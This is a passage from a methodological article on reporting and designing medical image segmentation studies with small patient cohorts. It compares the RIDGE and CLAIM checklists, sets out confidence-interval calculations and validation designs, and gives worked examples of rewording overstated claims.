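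When describing how the data were split, authors must state the level at which the sets are separate, ideally the patient or the hospital (item M-22), and must keep all of a patient's images in the same set (item M-23). A team that splits its data by slice and says so discloses the level but still fails M-23.

Items M-24 and M-25 forbid the "late split" described earlier. Teams may repeat images of rare conditions (oversampling) or add altered versions (augmentation) only after splitting the data, and only in the training set. The review *Deep learning for cardiac CT segmentation for congenital heart disease* (Yu, Amini and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that duplicated cases from an under-represented group. Readers of such a study need to know whether the cases were duplicated before or after the split.

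Item M-26 rules out using test patients for any decision about preprocessing, training or post-processing. A team can easily break this rule without noticing, for example by adding a step to remove stray specks it saw in its test outlines. The test patients have then influenced the model, so the team would need new patients to measure the improvement fairly.

Under item R-1, authors should give confidence intervals and show how performance varies between groups of patients, scanners or protocols. Small cohorts rarely have enough patients to compare groups. If 20 test patients include both sexes and two types of scanner, each combination has about five patients. With a standard deviation of 12 Dice points, the 95% confidence interval for the mean of five patients is about ±15 points. A plot of all 20 scores would be more informative than four averages.

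Under item R-5, a paper should include pictures of the model's worst results on internal and, if available, external patients. A small study could show every test patient, but its worst result may still be only a mild failure because rare failures can easily be absent from a few dozen patients, as the previous section showed.

Under item R-6, authors should report results on external data where possible and explain any statistically significant difference from the internal results. The word "significant" weakens this requirement for small studies. With 15 internal and 15 external patients and a standard deviation of 12 Dice points in both groups, a fall in the mean of less than about 9 points would not be significant. Authors could therefore comply without explaining a fall of 8 points, which might well matter to a hospital.

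The last of the ten, C-4, says that the results must support the conclusion and that authors must not overgeneralise. It applies directly when a study of 30 patients from one hospital concludes that its model works for patients in general. Maleki and colleagues don't define how much evidence a given claim needs, so authors and reviewers have to judge that themselves.

Item R-3, also useful for small cohorts, recommends a scatter plot of lesion sizes in the training, tuning and test sets. In the liver cancer study by Kutlu and colleagues, such a plot would have shown at a glance that small tumours were rare in the training set but common in the external test set.

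### No minimum number of patients

Neither RIDGE nor CLAIM sets a minimum cohort size, so a study with three test patients can comply with M-4 by reporting that number.

A single minimum number of patients would be hard to justify, because the number needed depends on the task and the claim. By the earlier calculations, an interval 4 Dice points wide requires about 11 patients when scores vary little and about 139 when they vary a lot. A minimum of 100 would rule out adequate studies of organs that are easy to segment, while a minimum of 20 could make inadequate studies of tumours look acceptable. It would be better to require authors to state the precision they were aiming for and show that their test set was large enough to achieve it.

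Maleki and colleagues are more specific about experts than about patients. They give no absolute rule, but write that segmentation tasks with unavoidable variation typically call for outlines from at least three independent experts. One set of outlines may be enough for training, but the test patients should ideally have several. A team with 20 test patients would then need 60 sets of outlines instead of 20, and may have to choose between more experts and more patients. More experts would show how far the reference standard can be trusted, but would do little to narrow the confidence interval, which depends mainly on the number of patients.

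### How CLAIM compares

The 2024 version of CLAIM has 44 items. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each, and Tejani and colleagues encourage them to explain any "no" or "not applicable". The table compares CLAIM's items on small cohorts with those in RIDGE.

| Topic | RIDGE | CLAIM (2024 update) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Number of patients, and the size of each set (M-4) | Size of the test set and how the team determined it (21) |
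| Split | By patient or hospital (M-22, M-23) | State the level, generally patient or higher (20) |
| Copies | Only after splitting (M-24, M-25) | No rule on the order |
| Test patients | No decisions based on them (M-26) | Describe how the team selected the final model (26) |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals (R-1) | Standard deviations and/or confidence intervals (29) |
| Failures | Pictures of the worst cases (R-5) | Information that helps explain incorrect results (39) |
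| External data | Results, and reasons for any significant difference (R-6) | Describe the external data, or justify having none (33) |
| Claims | Results must support the conclusion (C-4) | State limitations, including uncertainty and generalisability (40) |

CLAIM is stricter about sample size, because authors must explain how they arrived at the number. It recommends a power calculation where one applies. Authors could also answer that they used every patient with an expert outline, which would be the true explanation for many small studies.

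CLAIM is less strict about precision. A paper can satisfy item 29 with a standard deviation alone, leaving readers to calculate the confidence interval from the number of test patients. Item 38 mentions 95% confidence intervals, but only for classification. CLAIM's sample size advice also gives a method for classification studies but none for segmentation.

A supplementary table in the preprint of *RIDGE* (2024) marks 30 of its 46 items as present in CLAIM. It marks items M-24, M-25, M-26, R-5, R-6 and C-4 as absent from CLAIM and from the older STARD and TRIPOD checklists. The table somewhat exaggerates what is new, because it marks failure analysis as missing from the 2020 version of CLAIM, which had an item on incorrectly classified cases. The 2024 version of CLAIM also covers external testing and the availability of software. RIDGE's rules on copying images and on leaving the test patients'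 data untouched do fill gaps.

The two checklists also use different terms. In the CLAIM update, Tejani and colleagues prefer "reference standard" to "ground truth" because the expert's outline is itself uncertain. They note that "ground truth" comes from meteorology, where it means observations made on the ground instead of by remote sensing, and they reject "gold standard" for a similar reason. The choice affects how people read a Dice score, because "ground truth" implies that every difference from the expert's outline is the model's error, when some of it may be the expert's. RIDGE came out a few months later and still uses "ground truth" and "validation set", even though Moy is an author of both checklists. A team that follows both would do better to adopt CLAIM's terms, because they are less likely to mislead a doctor.

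### Judging the risk of bias without a segmentation tool

Yu and colleagues found no tool designed for judging segmentation studies, so they adapted PROBAST+AI, which is for prediction models. They replaced its section on predictors with one on input images and preprocessing, and its section on outcomes with one on the reference standard. They caution that nobody has independently validated the adapted version.

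In their review of cervical radiotherapy, Lancellotta and colleagues chose QUADAS-2, a tool designed for diagnostic accuracy studies, to assess segmentation studies, and added points specific to AI. They reasoned that segmentation studies resemble diagnostic ones because both compare a new method's output with a reference standard.

A study's risk rating can depend on the assessment tool. Lancellotta and colleagues included external validation in their version's section on the AI model, and this led to concerns about 17 of 25 segmentation studies. Yu and colleagues rated the evaluation in three of their 14 studies as low risk overall, but two of those three had no external test and would have raised concerns under the other scheme. Readers therefore can't compare the share of "high-risk" studies across reviews without checking what each team counted as a risk.

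Ratings can also differ between people who use the same tool. *AID-RT*, a proposal for documenting radiotherapy AI, describes a test in which six researchers independently scored ten papers on segmentation and treatment planning with the TRIPOD and PROBAST tools. They agreed no more often than they would have by chance. Ten papers is a small sample, but the result is a reason to be careful with ratings made by only one or two people.

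Yu and colleagues rated the risk of bias in model development as "unclear" in all 14 studies and in model evaluation as "unclear" in nine, mostly because the papers left out details needed to judge it.

### How far authors comply

Maleki and colleagues applied RIDGE to 19 published papers. Most omitted one or more critical items on methods. The papers often didn't explain the choice of reference standard, measure disagreement between experts or confirm that oversampling came after the data split. Many neither stated nor made clear whether test patients had influenced decisions about the model. The papers also often left out results on external data and pictures of the worst cases. Maleki and colleagues give no percentages, and they note that a missing statement doesn't prove that the authors broke the rule. All 19 papers predate the checklist, so the findings describe reporting without RIDGE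 and can't show whether RIDGE improves it.

Much more evidence is available on CLAIM. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) is an umbrella review (one that combines the results of earlier reviews). It includes item-by-item ratings of 421 studies on all kinds of imaging AI, using the 2020 version of the checklist, which has 42 items. The median study reported 26 items, and the median compliance was 68%. This is higher than 26 out of 42, or 62%, because compliance excludes items that don't apply to a study. For example, if a study reports 26 items and four others don't apply, its compliance is 26 out of 38, or 68%.

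Eleven items were missing from at least half of the studies to which they applied. They include several that matter most for small cohorts: how the sample size was determined, the statistical uncertainty of the results, the characteristics of the patients in each set, and an analysis of failures. Reviewers marked another item, the level at which the data were split, as not applicable in at least half of the papers. This is puzzling, because any study with separate training and test data has split them at some level. The compliance figure for that item excludes these papers, so it is little help in estimating how often authors fail to report a slice-level split.

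Reviews of segmentation and related research show similar gaps. Yu and colleagues applied the 2024 version of CLAIM to the 14 heart studies they reviewed. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* applied it to 34 heart imaging studies, not all of them on segmentation, and found that adherence averaged 71%.

| Element | Heart CT segmentation, 14 studies | Heart imaging in radiotherapy, 34 studies |
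|---|---|---|
| Handling of missing data | 0 | 7 (21%) |
| Variability between or within raters | 2 (14%) | 6 (18%) |
| External testing | 2 (14%) | 11 (32%) |

The two segmentation studies credited with addressing rater variability described ways to reduce it but did not measure it. None of the 14 studies explained how the team determined its sample size. This is a serious omission because many test sets were small. Yu and colleagues list a test set for ten studies, five of which had 11 to 19 test patients.

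According to Yu and colleagues, all 14 heart studies split their data by patient, compared with only six of the 20 segmentation papers in the review of coronary artery imaging described earlier. But Yu and colleagues' table gives no numbers for the split in three of the 14, so readers can't check those.

Authors tend to report what they built more fully than how they tested it. All 14 of the heart segmentation studies described the model, and 12 described the training. A larger review, *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, scored 325 studies on an expanded version of CLAIM. Average adherence was 98% for the title and abstract but about 50% for the methods.

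These percentages depend partly on who does the scoring. In the umbrella review, 28 of the 33 reviews used more than one reader, but only three measured how consistent the ratings were. Two of these found high agreement on overall scores (above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect), although in one, agreement varied between items. One of the most common difficulties reviewers mentioned was deciding whether a paper had reported something "sufficiently".

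### Do journals make a difference?

The umbrella review found higher compliance in studies published after CLAIM appeared in 2020 than in earlier ones, but the total number of reported items didn't differ significantly between the two periods. General standards may have risen anyway, so the higher compliance doesn't show that the checklist caused the improvement. Compliance has also shown no upward trend since 2020, although one would be expected if more authors were adopting the checklist each year. Reporting of sample size improved somewhat after 2020, but most studies still left it out.

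Studies in journals with a high impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, complied better. Among the ten journals with the most papers in the review, *Radiology* had the highest median compliance. Its publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, also publishes the journal in which CLAIM appeared. Endorsement of CLAIM may have helped, but leading journals also attract experienced teams and have stricter peer review, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

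A better test would follow journals that start to require a checklist and compare them with similar journals that don't. The umbrella review contains no such comparison. Such a study would be hard to do now because imaging journals rarely require authors to use an AI guideline, though many recommend CLAIM. Follow-up studies of STARD, the older checklist for diagnostic studies, found slow but significant improvements, so CLAIM's effect may take longer to appear.

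A requirement would also have to go beyond a completed form, since an author can tick "yes" beside sample size just because the paper mentions the number of scans. CLAIM encourages authors to give the page and line for every "yes", which makes checking quicker, but an editor or reviewer still has to do it. The umbrella review recommends audits for this reason.

### Does disclosure improve a weak study?

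A study can satisfy a reporting checklist and still have a weak design. For example, a study might have 12 patients from one hospital, outlines by one expert and a slice-level split. If its authors report all of this, explain that they used every available patient and justify the lack of external data, they can answer "yes" to nearly every item in CLAIM. Stating the level of the split would satisfy item 20, even though CLAIM advises against that kind of split. A larger and better study could score lower if it described its methods in less detail.

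A total score counts every checklist item equally, so sharing patients between training and testing, which can ruin a result, lowers the score no more than a missing funding statement. Tejani and colleagues write that CLAIM was not designed as a scoring system, though reviewers often use it as one. The umbrella review suggests giving more important items more weight in future versions.

Disclosure still lets readers see a study's weaknesses. Suppose a paper reports an average Dice score of 0.88 for 12 test patients, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Readers can calculate a 95% interval of 0.84 to 0.92. If the paper also reports a slice-level split, they know that the score is probably too high and can disregard both the average and the interval. Without these details, they couldn't distinguish this score from one produced by a sound study. As described earlier, though, only 77 of 221 segmentation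 papers from one conference gave enough information to estimate an interval.

*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* also found incomplete reporting in brain imaging, where none of the 91 studies it reviewed fully met CLAIM or TRIPOD-AI. It warns that incomplete reporting can hide data leakage and overfitting. The review rated 85 of the 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage, but those ratings relied on the same incomplete reports and may have missed some cases.

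Two entries in Yu and colleagues' table of heart studies show what readers can and can't learn from reported numbers. One lists a cohort of 110 patients, but its three sets contain 76, 7 and 19, which total 102. Readers can see that either the study or the review left eight patients unaccounted for, but only because the numbers were reported. The other entry lists 20 patients, with 19 for training and one for validation. The team may have tested its model on a single patient, or it may have used leave-one-out cross-validation, which would test all 20 and provide far more evidence. Readers can't tell which design the team used, though one more sentence would have made it clear.

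Many readers see only the abstract, so they miss anything disclosed elsewhere in the paper. CLAIM addresses this in item 2, which says the abstract should give the number of patients or examinations and the level at which the data were split. Readers would find a Dice score much less persuasive if the abstract also stated that the study had 12 patients and split the data by slice.

Some RIDGE items require more than disclosure. A team that used its test patients to choose settings fails M-26 however openly it reports this, and a paper that claims too much fails C-4. Readers can check C-4 from the paper itself, but they usually have to take the authors' word on M-26, because a finished manuscript doesn't show months of informal decisions. A protocol written beforehand would help, but access to the full protocol is another of the 11 items that most studies in the umbrella review left out.

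Checklists probably help most when researchers read them before starting a study. Researchers who know they must report the level at which they split the data and explain the size of the test set have a reason to split by patient and plan that size in advance. If they read the checklist after testing, it can only reveal mistakes they have already made. Adherence studies can't measure the benefit of reading a checklist early because they assess finished papers.

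### Too many lists?

The documents in Ochman and colleagues' review range from about 10 items to 58. A team that completes both CLAIM and RIDGE has to give 90 answers, many of them to similar questions. There are also specialist checklists, such as *PRIME 2.0* for AI in heart imaging, which is intended to complement general guidelines. A team that segments the heart could therefore reasonably use all three checklists before it considers those for prediction or clinical trials.

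The burden of completing reporting checklists falls most heavily on small teams, which are also the most likely to have small cohorts. Long checklists may encourage authors to tick boxes without much thought, and reviewers may not have time to check the answers. *MAIC–10 brief quality checklist for publications using artificial intelligence and medical images* condensed six earlier documents into a short list to address this problem. However, a short list has less room for details such as when a team made copies of its images, and it adds to the number of checklists to choose from.

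Having several reporting guidelines can be justified, because a randomised trial and a first test of a model on 20 old scans need to report different information. Ochman and colleagues found that no single imaging guideline covers every stage from developing a model to monitoring it after its introduction. The overlap between CLAIM and RIDGE is harder to justify, since both apply to the same papers. A small segmentation study could avoid most of the duplication by completing CLAIM and adding the RIDGE items on copied images, test patients not used in development, worst cases, and whether the results support the conclusions.

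## How should a study of a few dozen patients be designed and worded?

In October 2026, Memon and colleagues published three average Dice scores (0.870, 0.691 and 0.495) for one network design, all from the same 16 patients. All three are calculated correctly, and the study is a useful worked example because it gives enough detail to explain why they differ.

### One network, three scores

The network outlines the coronary arteries one CT slice at a time. It gives every pixel a probability, and pixels above a chosen threshold count as artery.

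| Dice score | How the team divided the data | What the average covers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.870 | Slices of all patients mixed | Test slices | Fixed at 0.5 |
| 0.691 | 11 patients for training, 2 for tuning, 3 for testing | 777 slices from 3 patients | 0.25, chosen on the tuning patients |
| 0.495 | Five-fold cross-validation by patient | 16 patient averages | Chosen in each fold on 2 tuning patients |

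The score of 0.870 comes from a test with data leakage, so it can't be used as an estimate for new patients. The test's settings also differ slightly from those of the others. Its threshold was fixed, and early stopping monitored the same slices used to calculate the score, although it never triggered.

The other two scores differ mainly in which patients they cover. Each model had 10 or 11 training patients and two tuning patients, and all were trained the same way. All three held-out patients were also in fold 1 of the cross-validation, along with one other patient, and fold 1 had the highest average of the five folds (0.656). The 12 patients in the other folds averaged 0.44, so the random split had put three easy patients in the test set. With scores this varied, the average of three randomly chosen patients would fall between about 0.32 and 0.67 in 95% of draws.

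Fold 5 had the lowest average, 0.257, and its result was still poor when Memon and colleagues retrained the model with a different random seed. They attribute much of the poor result to the threshold. In the repeated run, they chose a threshold of 0.60 using the two tuning patients, and at that threshold the model missed most of the artery pixels in the test patients. Two patients are too few to set a threshold reliably. Even on the main split, the chosen threshold ranged from 0.20 to 0.55 over five training runs.

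### Which score should lead the abstract?

The abstract first reports a score of 0.691, then 0.697 ± 0.012 from five further training runs. The ± 0.012 describes only how much the score changes when the team retrains the network and tests it on the same three patients, but a hurried reader could take it as the precision of the result. The standard deviation between the 16 patients is 0.169, 14 times as large.

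The cross-validation score should lead instead, because it covers every patient. With a mean of 0.495, a standard deviation of 0.169 and 16 patients, the 95% t interval is

0.495 ± 2.13 × 0.169 / √16

or about 0.40 to 0.59. The interval is approximate because cross-validation scores are not fully independent. The 0.691 lies well outside it.

Memon and colleagues also calculated a volumetric Dice score, which compares a patient's whole artery tree at once. In the slice average, a slice with a few artery pixels counts as much as one that shows a large vessel. The volumetric score is closer to what a doctor would want to know. Its cross-validated mean was 0.565, with an interval of about 0.51 to 0.62. The three held-out patients had volumetric scores of 0.738, 0.725 and 0.674, averaged over five training runs. A t interval from those three values runs from 0.63 to 0.80, which excludes 0.565.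 The three patients were easy to segment and unusually similar, so their scores didn't show how much patients vary.

The held-out score comes from only three patients, too few for a headline result. It does have two advantages over the cross-validation average. It describes a single model that the team could release, and the test patients played no part in choosing that model's settings. In the cross-validation, Memon and colleagues chose the image contrast partly using two of the test patients. They disclose this, and it probably did not raise the average much, since one of the two was in the weakest fold.

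The abstract reports that, in cross-validation, the network had the highest slice score in folds 1 to 4 and the lowest mean HD95, with overlap statistically comparable to that of two simpler models. It gives neither average and leaves out fold 5. A better sentence would be: "In five-fold cross-validation on 16 patients from one public dataset, the mean volumetric Dice score was 0.57 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.62, range 0.38 to 0.73), similar to that of a simpler single-window network."

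Memon and colleagues nevertheless deserve credit for publishing results that many teams would have left out. They report the leaky score beside the proper ones and explain why it is too high. They also compared their network with two simpler ones on the same patients, using paired tests and a correction for multiple comparisons, and reported that no difference was significant. The simpler single-window network had a slightly higher volumetric score (0.583), and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 5.4 points in its favour to 1.1 points in favour of the new network. They conclude that the new design has "the best boundary accuracy", which goes too far because the interval for its HD95 advantage over the single-window network includes zero.

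### One test set or cross-validation?

A team with outlined scans from 20 to 60 patients first has to decide what will be new when the model is used, such as the patients or the hospitals. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) puts this choice before any decision about folds. To support a claim about new patients, the team has to keep all of each test patient's data out of training, and for new hospitals, all data from each test hospital. Repeating a split made at the wrong level makes the estimate more stable, but it still doesn't measure the performance being claimed.

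The next choice is between one held-out test set and cross-validation. The table assumes 50 patients and a standard deviation of 12 Dice points.

| Design | Training patients per model | Test patients | 95% interval | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out 10 | 40 | 10 | ±8.6 points | One model |
| Hold out 25 | 25 | 25 | ±5.0 points | One model, perhaps a weaker one |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 40 | 50 | about ±3.4 points | The training procedure |

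For most teams that train their own network, cross-validation is a better choice than a single held-out set. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) compared the two on medical images and found that cross-validation predicted later test performance more accurately, especially in small samples. The study recommends running cross-validation on all the development data to choose settings, then retraining the chosen configuration on the same data. It also warns that there is "no escaping the impact of a small sample size" by moving images between sets. The study concerns classification, but its reasoning about scarce patients applies equally to segmentation.

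Repeating the cross-validation with new splits averages out the chance effects of any one split. The team should first average each patient's scores over the repetitions and then calculate the interval from one value per patient, so that a study of 50 patients still has a sample size of 50. The number of repetitions worth running depends on the network, and Eve and colleagues show that results from the first few splits partly predict how much additional splits would help. Three repetitions of five-fold cross-validation already take 15 training runs. With only 20 patients, a team could instead leave out one patient at a time, which takes 20 runs with 19 training patients in each.

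A single test set is better for evaluating a finished commercial model, which needs no training patients. A team that plans to release one particular model also needs to test that model, ideally on patients who arrive after development has ended. For example, the team could cross-validate on its 40 existing patients, train the final model on all of them, and test it once on the next 20.

Any design should spread the cases known to be difficult evenly across the groups of patients. If eight of 40 patients have small tumours, each of four folds should get two of them. Balancing the groups in advance is more reliable than dividing patients at random and then checking for significant differences, because a comparison with only 10 test patients will miss most imbalances.

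### How many training patients are enough?

A learning curve shows how a model's score changes as its training set grows, so a team can use it to estimate how many patients it can spare for testing. The table gives average or median Dice scores, with the number of training patients in brackets.

| Study | Structure | Few training patients | More training patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generalizable deep learning framework for 3D medical image segmentation* | Bone, CT | 0.92 (3) and 0.94 (10) | 0.94 (40) |
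| *Validation of musculoskeletal segmentation model with uncertainty estimation* | Muscles and bones from hip to knee, CT | 0.931 (10) | 0.947 (40) |
| Buser and colleagues | Wilms tumour, a childhood kidney cancer, MRI | 0.38 (5) and 0.84 (10) | 0.91 (45) |
| Cavicchioli and colleagues | Pancreas, CT | 0.70 (25) and 0.79 (50) | 0.88 (1,170) |

Three training patients were nearly enough for bone. *Generalizable deep learning framework for 3D medical image segmentation* (2025) reports the same average with 10 patients as with 40. Bone is bright on CT, and one scan contains a lot of it. The network also worked on small patches cut from each scan in three directions, so a few patients provided many different examples.

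The test set had only 13 patients, so the interval for each average is about ±3.6 points and the curve is less certain than it looks. Training on 10 patients and testing on the other 43 would have narrowed the interval to about ±1.8 points, probably with no loss of average accuracy. The extra training patients did help with individual cases, mainly those where the model trained on three patients had done worst, but the model trained on 40 did slightly worse on three others.

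*Validation of musculoskeletal segmentation model with uncertainty estimation* (2025) found a similarly flat curve, with no significant gain in the average from 30 to 40 training cases. But the standard deviation fell from 3.4 points with 10 cases to 1.3 with 40. Looking only at the average would miss most of the benefit, which was probably fewer poor outlines.

The pancreas is much harder to segment because it fills less than 0.5% of an abdominal scan, varies in shape and has little contrast with its surroundings. Cavicchioli and colleagues tested on 130 patients, so their curve is more precise than the others. Cutting the training set from 50 scans to 25 lowered the median by 9 points. A team with 60 patients would lose too much accuracy by moving half of them to a test set, so cross-validation would be the only sensible design.

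The curve also depends on the network. With 25 pancreas scans, the team's own network scored 0.70 and a two-dimensional version of nnU-Net scored 0.46. With 1,170 scans, they scored 0.88 and 0.86. A large advantage in a small study may therefore mean that a network needs less data, and the advantage may disappear with more data.

In a larger cohort, *Automated Lesion Segmentation of Stroke MRI Using nnU-Net* (2026) found that doubling the training set from 218 to 436 cases raised the Dice score by 0.023, and that increasing it to 655 added only 0.012. A team with several hundred cases can move many of them to the test set with little loss in Dice score.

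More images of the same patients can only partly substitute for more patients. Heller, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal phase coverage and patient cohort size*, trained networks to outline the heart chambers and heart muscle on CT. Training on 20 patients with 20 images each, taken at different moments of the heartbeat, gave a Dice score of 0.89. Training on 110 other patients with one image each gave 0.87. The extra images were useful because the test also covered the whole heartbeat. But both the Dice score and HD95 became markedly worse when they trained on only five patients. The test set had 80 images from four patients. Heller and colleagues rightly averaged within each patient before calculating intervals, but a Dice difference of 0.02 between averages over four patients is still weak evidence about patients in general.

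A team can draw its own learning curve by training on 5, 10 and 20 patients and scoring the model on the rest. It should use only development patients for this. If the curve is flat, the team can use fewer folds or a larger test set.

### Deciding the analysis in advance

If a team makes a choice before seeing results, it doesn't have to correct for that choice later. A dated, one-page protocol can be enough for a small study. It should specify the main metric and how the team will average it, the rule for excluding scans, the definition of a failed outline, the comparison model and the smallest difference that would matter. It should also include a rule for scoring a patient for whom the model marks nothing, since the Hausdorff distance is then undefined.

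Fixing the settings in advance is particularly valuable when patients are scarce. Nested cross-validation can separate tuning from testing, but it multiplies the training runs. Baygin and colleagues point out that it adds little when the whole model is specified beforehand and tested on enough untouched data. In *The feasibility of training nnU-Net to segment pediatric Wilms tumor*, Buser, Meijer and colleagues (2026) used nnU-Net with almost all its default settings, so they needed no separate tuning patients. The unstable thresholds in the coronary study suggest the same approach. A fixed threshold of 0.5 may not be the best, but two tuning patients are too few to find a better one reliably.

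When writing the protocol, researchers should also check that the planned test could detect a realistic difference with the planned sample size. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common paired test, cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2 / 2ⁿ for n pairs. With five pairs that minimum is 0.0625, so the result cannot be significant at the 5% level even if all five differences favor the same method. Significance at that level requires at least six pairs, and detecting a realistic difference takes many more. Memon and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their comparison of five training runs with and without one input channel. Those runs also shared the same three test patients, so even a significant result would not have been evidence about other patients.

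### Public data as an external test

A team with 40 local patients can often find several hundred more in public collections. *A WEb-Accessible comprehensiVE platform for automatic vestibular schwannoma segmentation* (2026) describes models that outline a benign tumour of the balance nerve. The researchers trained the models on 93 cases from their own institution. The mean Dice score was 0.89 on 20 more local cases and 0.86 on 242 public ones. The public cases provide much stronger evidence than the 20 local ones, and downloading them took far less work than outlining them would have.

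Memon and colleagues hope to test their network on two public collections. One is ImageCAS, for which Pedersson and colleagues have published outlines of 800 scans. If scores vary as much there as they did among the 16 patients, testing on 100 of those scans would give an interval of about ±2 points for volumetric Dice, compared with ±6 in the cross-validation.

A team can also do the reverse, training on public data and keeping all its local patients for testing, so that 40 outlined patients become 40 test patients. The result then applies directly to the team's own hospital. The stroke study used a version of this design, training on one public collection and testing on 432 patients from two others.

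Before testing on a public collection, the team must check that it shares no patients with the training data, including any data used for pretraining. They should also check whether its outlines follow different rules, for example about how far to trace thin branches. The team should run the test only once, with the finished model.

### A ladder of claims

Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, set out how to interpret each stage of evidence. A retrospective study with a patient-level split supports "technical feasibility only", and an independent external test supports portability "to the tested setting". Later stages cover prospective use, regulated products and benefit to patients. The table adapts this idea to segmentation.

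| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible on these patients | A patient-level split and a score for every patient | Whether the patients are typical |
| Accurate at this hospital | Consecutive or randomly chosen patients, a finished model, an interval narrow enough for the purpose, a count of failures | Accuracy elsewhere |
| Accurate at other hospitals | Several outside hospitals, with results for each | Whether the outlines help anyone |
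| Useful in care | Prospective use, with correction time, missed errors and the effect on dose or another clinical measurement | Usually, whether patients live longer or have fewer side effects |

Most studies of a few dozen patients support only the claim that a segmentation method is feasible. Whether a study can also claim a level of accuracy at one hospital depends less on its size than on how the team chose the patients. If the team included consecutive patients, such as the last 40, the average accuracy and its confidence interval apply to that hospital, at least until its scanners or patients change. The average may be too high for the hospital's ordinary patients if the team picked 40 scans because they were clear and already outlined.

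A team that tested its model at one outside hospital can claim accuracy only for that hospital. The steps don't have to be done in strict order. For example, a hospital can measure how much time a commercial model saves its staff without knowing how the model performs elsewhere. Zahran and colleagues likewise describe their stages as positions on a path rather than a ranking of study quality.

### Three overclaims reworded

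Suppose a study tests a model on 20 patients from one hospital and finds a mean Dice score of 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.08 and no complete failures. These results don't support the claim that "the model is robust and generalisable", because the study did not test the model on other scanners or patients. A wording that matches the evidence would be: "In 20 patients from one hospital, the mean Dice score was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.92). No outline failed completely, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The study did not test the model at other hospitals."

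*Generalizable deep learning framework for 3D medical image segmentation* calls its models' generalizability good because "the results are consistently good for all subjects." The patients varied widely in age, injury and scanner, which is a strength, though most had been referred to a 3D-printing centre at one Swedish university hospital. But the results were not consistently good, since the windpipe score in the lung task averaged 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.16. The paper also cites a knee scan that scored 0.95 although the training scans contained no knees, which is interesting but comes from one patient. For bone, the evidence supports this wording: "In 13 varied patients, mostly from one hospital, the mean Dice score was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 0.98). One scan of a knee, a joint absent from the training data, scored 0.95."

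*Enhancing Approaches to Detect Papilloma-Associated Hyperostosis Using a Few-Shot Transfer Learning Framework* (2026) describes a Dice score of 0.48 ± 0.06 in 20 patients as "stable and relevant segmentation performance" and calls the approach viable for building algorithms to support diagnosis. The task was to outline thickened bone beside a rare tumour of the nose and sinuses. If two outlines are the same size, a score of 0.48 means that less than half of each lies inside the other. The more impressive result is that an ordinary nnU-Net, trained from scratch, scored only 0.09. A fairer summary would be: "In cross-validation on 20 patients, pretraining and data augmentation raised the mean Dice score from 0.09 to 0.48. The outlines still miss or misplace much of the thickened bone, and the study did not test whether they help doctors."

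All three rewordings are longer than the originals, but they contain numbers that a reader can use. The brain MRI study *A Central-Vein-Sign-Aware Deep-Learning Pipeline* shows that authors can write this way in an abstract. The abstract states that the team chose its thresholds on the same eight scans it used for evaluation, calls the figures "single-centre development-set estimates" and adds that they are "likely optimistic". The subtitle calls the work an exploratory feasibility study. Even someone who reads only the abstract can tell that the study is not evidence of clinical accuracy.

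### What to publish

A small study has one advantage over a large one, which is that its complete results fit on a page. They should include:

- **Every patient's score.** A table with one row per patient can give the Dice score, a boundary distance, the size of the structure and the scanner. Other researchers can use it to calculate any interval, plan their own studies or pool several small cohorts.
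- **The interval and how the team calculated it.** One clear form is "0.57 (95% t interval over 16 patients, 0.51 to 0.62)".
- **The worst cases.** Pictures of the three lowest-scoring patients, with a likely reason for each, tell a doctor more than three typical examples.
- **The split lists.** These say which patients were in the training, tuning and test sets, or in each fold.
- **The number of models tried.** This includes abandoned versions and repeated runs, since readers need it to judge how much selection may have raised the best score.

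The coronary study shows why the last two items are useful. Because Memon and colleagues list the patients in each fold, a reader can see that the three held-out patients were all in the best-scoring fold. They also trained the same configuration six times under the slice-level split and got scores from 0.868 to 0.881. That range was as wide as most of the differences between the network variants they compared, so they concluded that they could not tell which components helped. However, they show per-patient scores only in a figure and offer the underlying data on request, where a table of 16 rows would have been more useful.

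Patients with rare diseases may be easier to recognise from such a table. Random identifiers help, and a team can leave out age and scan date without weakening the statistics.

### Would strict demands silence research on rare diseases?

Some diseases will never provide enough patients for a large study. Even at the Dutch national centre for childhood cancer, Buser and colleagues found only 56 eligible patients with Wilms tumour in six years. A rule that every study needs several hundred patients and three outside hospitals would keep their work from being published, and other centres would have to repeat it.

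The requirements here are mostly about wording and disclosure, which take the same effort for 15 patients as for 1,500. A study of any size can claim feasibility. Reviewers should therefore not insist on external data for a paper that claims only feasibility, and journals should publish such papers. If journals reject them, authors will have a reason to claim more than they found.

Buser and colleagues' results show why a study should report more than the median. With 45 training patients, the median Dice score for the 11 test patients was 0.91. But the model never outlined anything in one patient, who had a tumour in each kidney, never reached 0.80 in another, and reached it in a third only with many training patients. All three had tumours smaller than 13 mL, compared with a median of 324 mL in the whole cohort. One complete failure in 11 is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere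 from less than 1% to about 41%, so the study is too small to show how common such failures are, but it suggests that other centres should look for them in small tumours.

Buser and colleagues suggest that, for rare diseases, a model with a clearly defined scope may be better than one meant to cover every unusual case. Doctors would outline or closely check the cases outside that scope. This is practical when there are few patients, but a scope chosen after seeing the failures is only a hypothesis, which the team should test on new patients. If the team excludes tumours below 13 mL because the model failed on them, the remaining scores will rise automatically. Here, that limit would exclude at least three of 11 test patients. The team should therefore report how many patients fall outside the scope, as well as the score for everyone.

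Collaboration can improve a study of a rare disease more than any choice of statistics. Five centres with 12 patients each can together study 60 patients from five hospitals, and the number of hospitals matters as much as the number of patients. If privacy rules prevent the centres from sharing scans, they can share models instead, as the hospitals in the brain tumour challenge did. Without a formal collaboration, later researchers can still combine small studies that publish every patient's score and use the same definitions.

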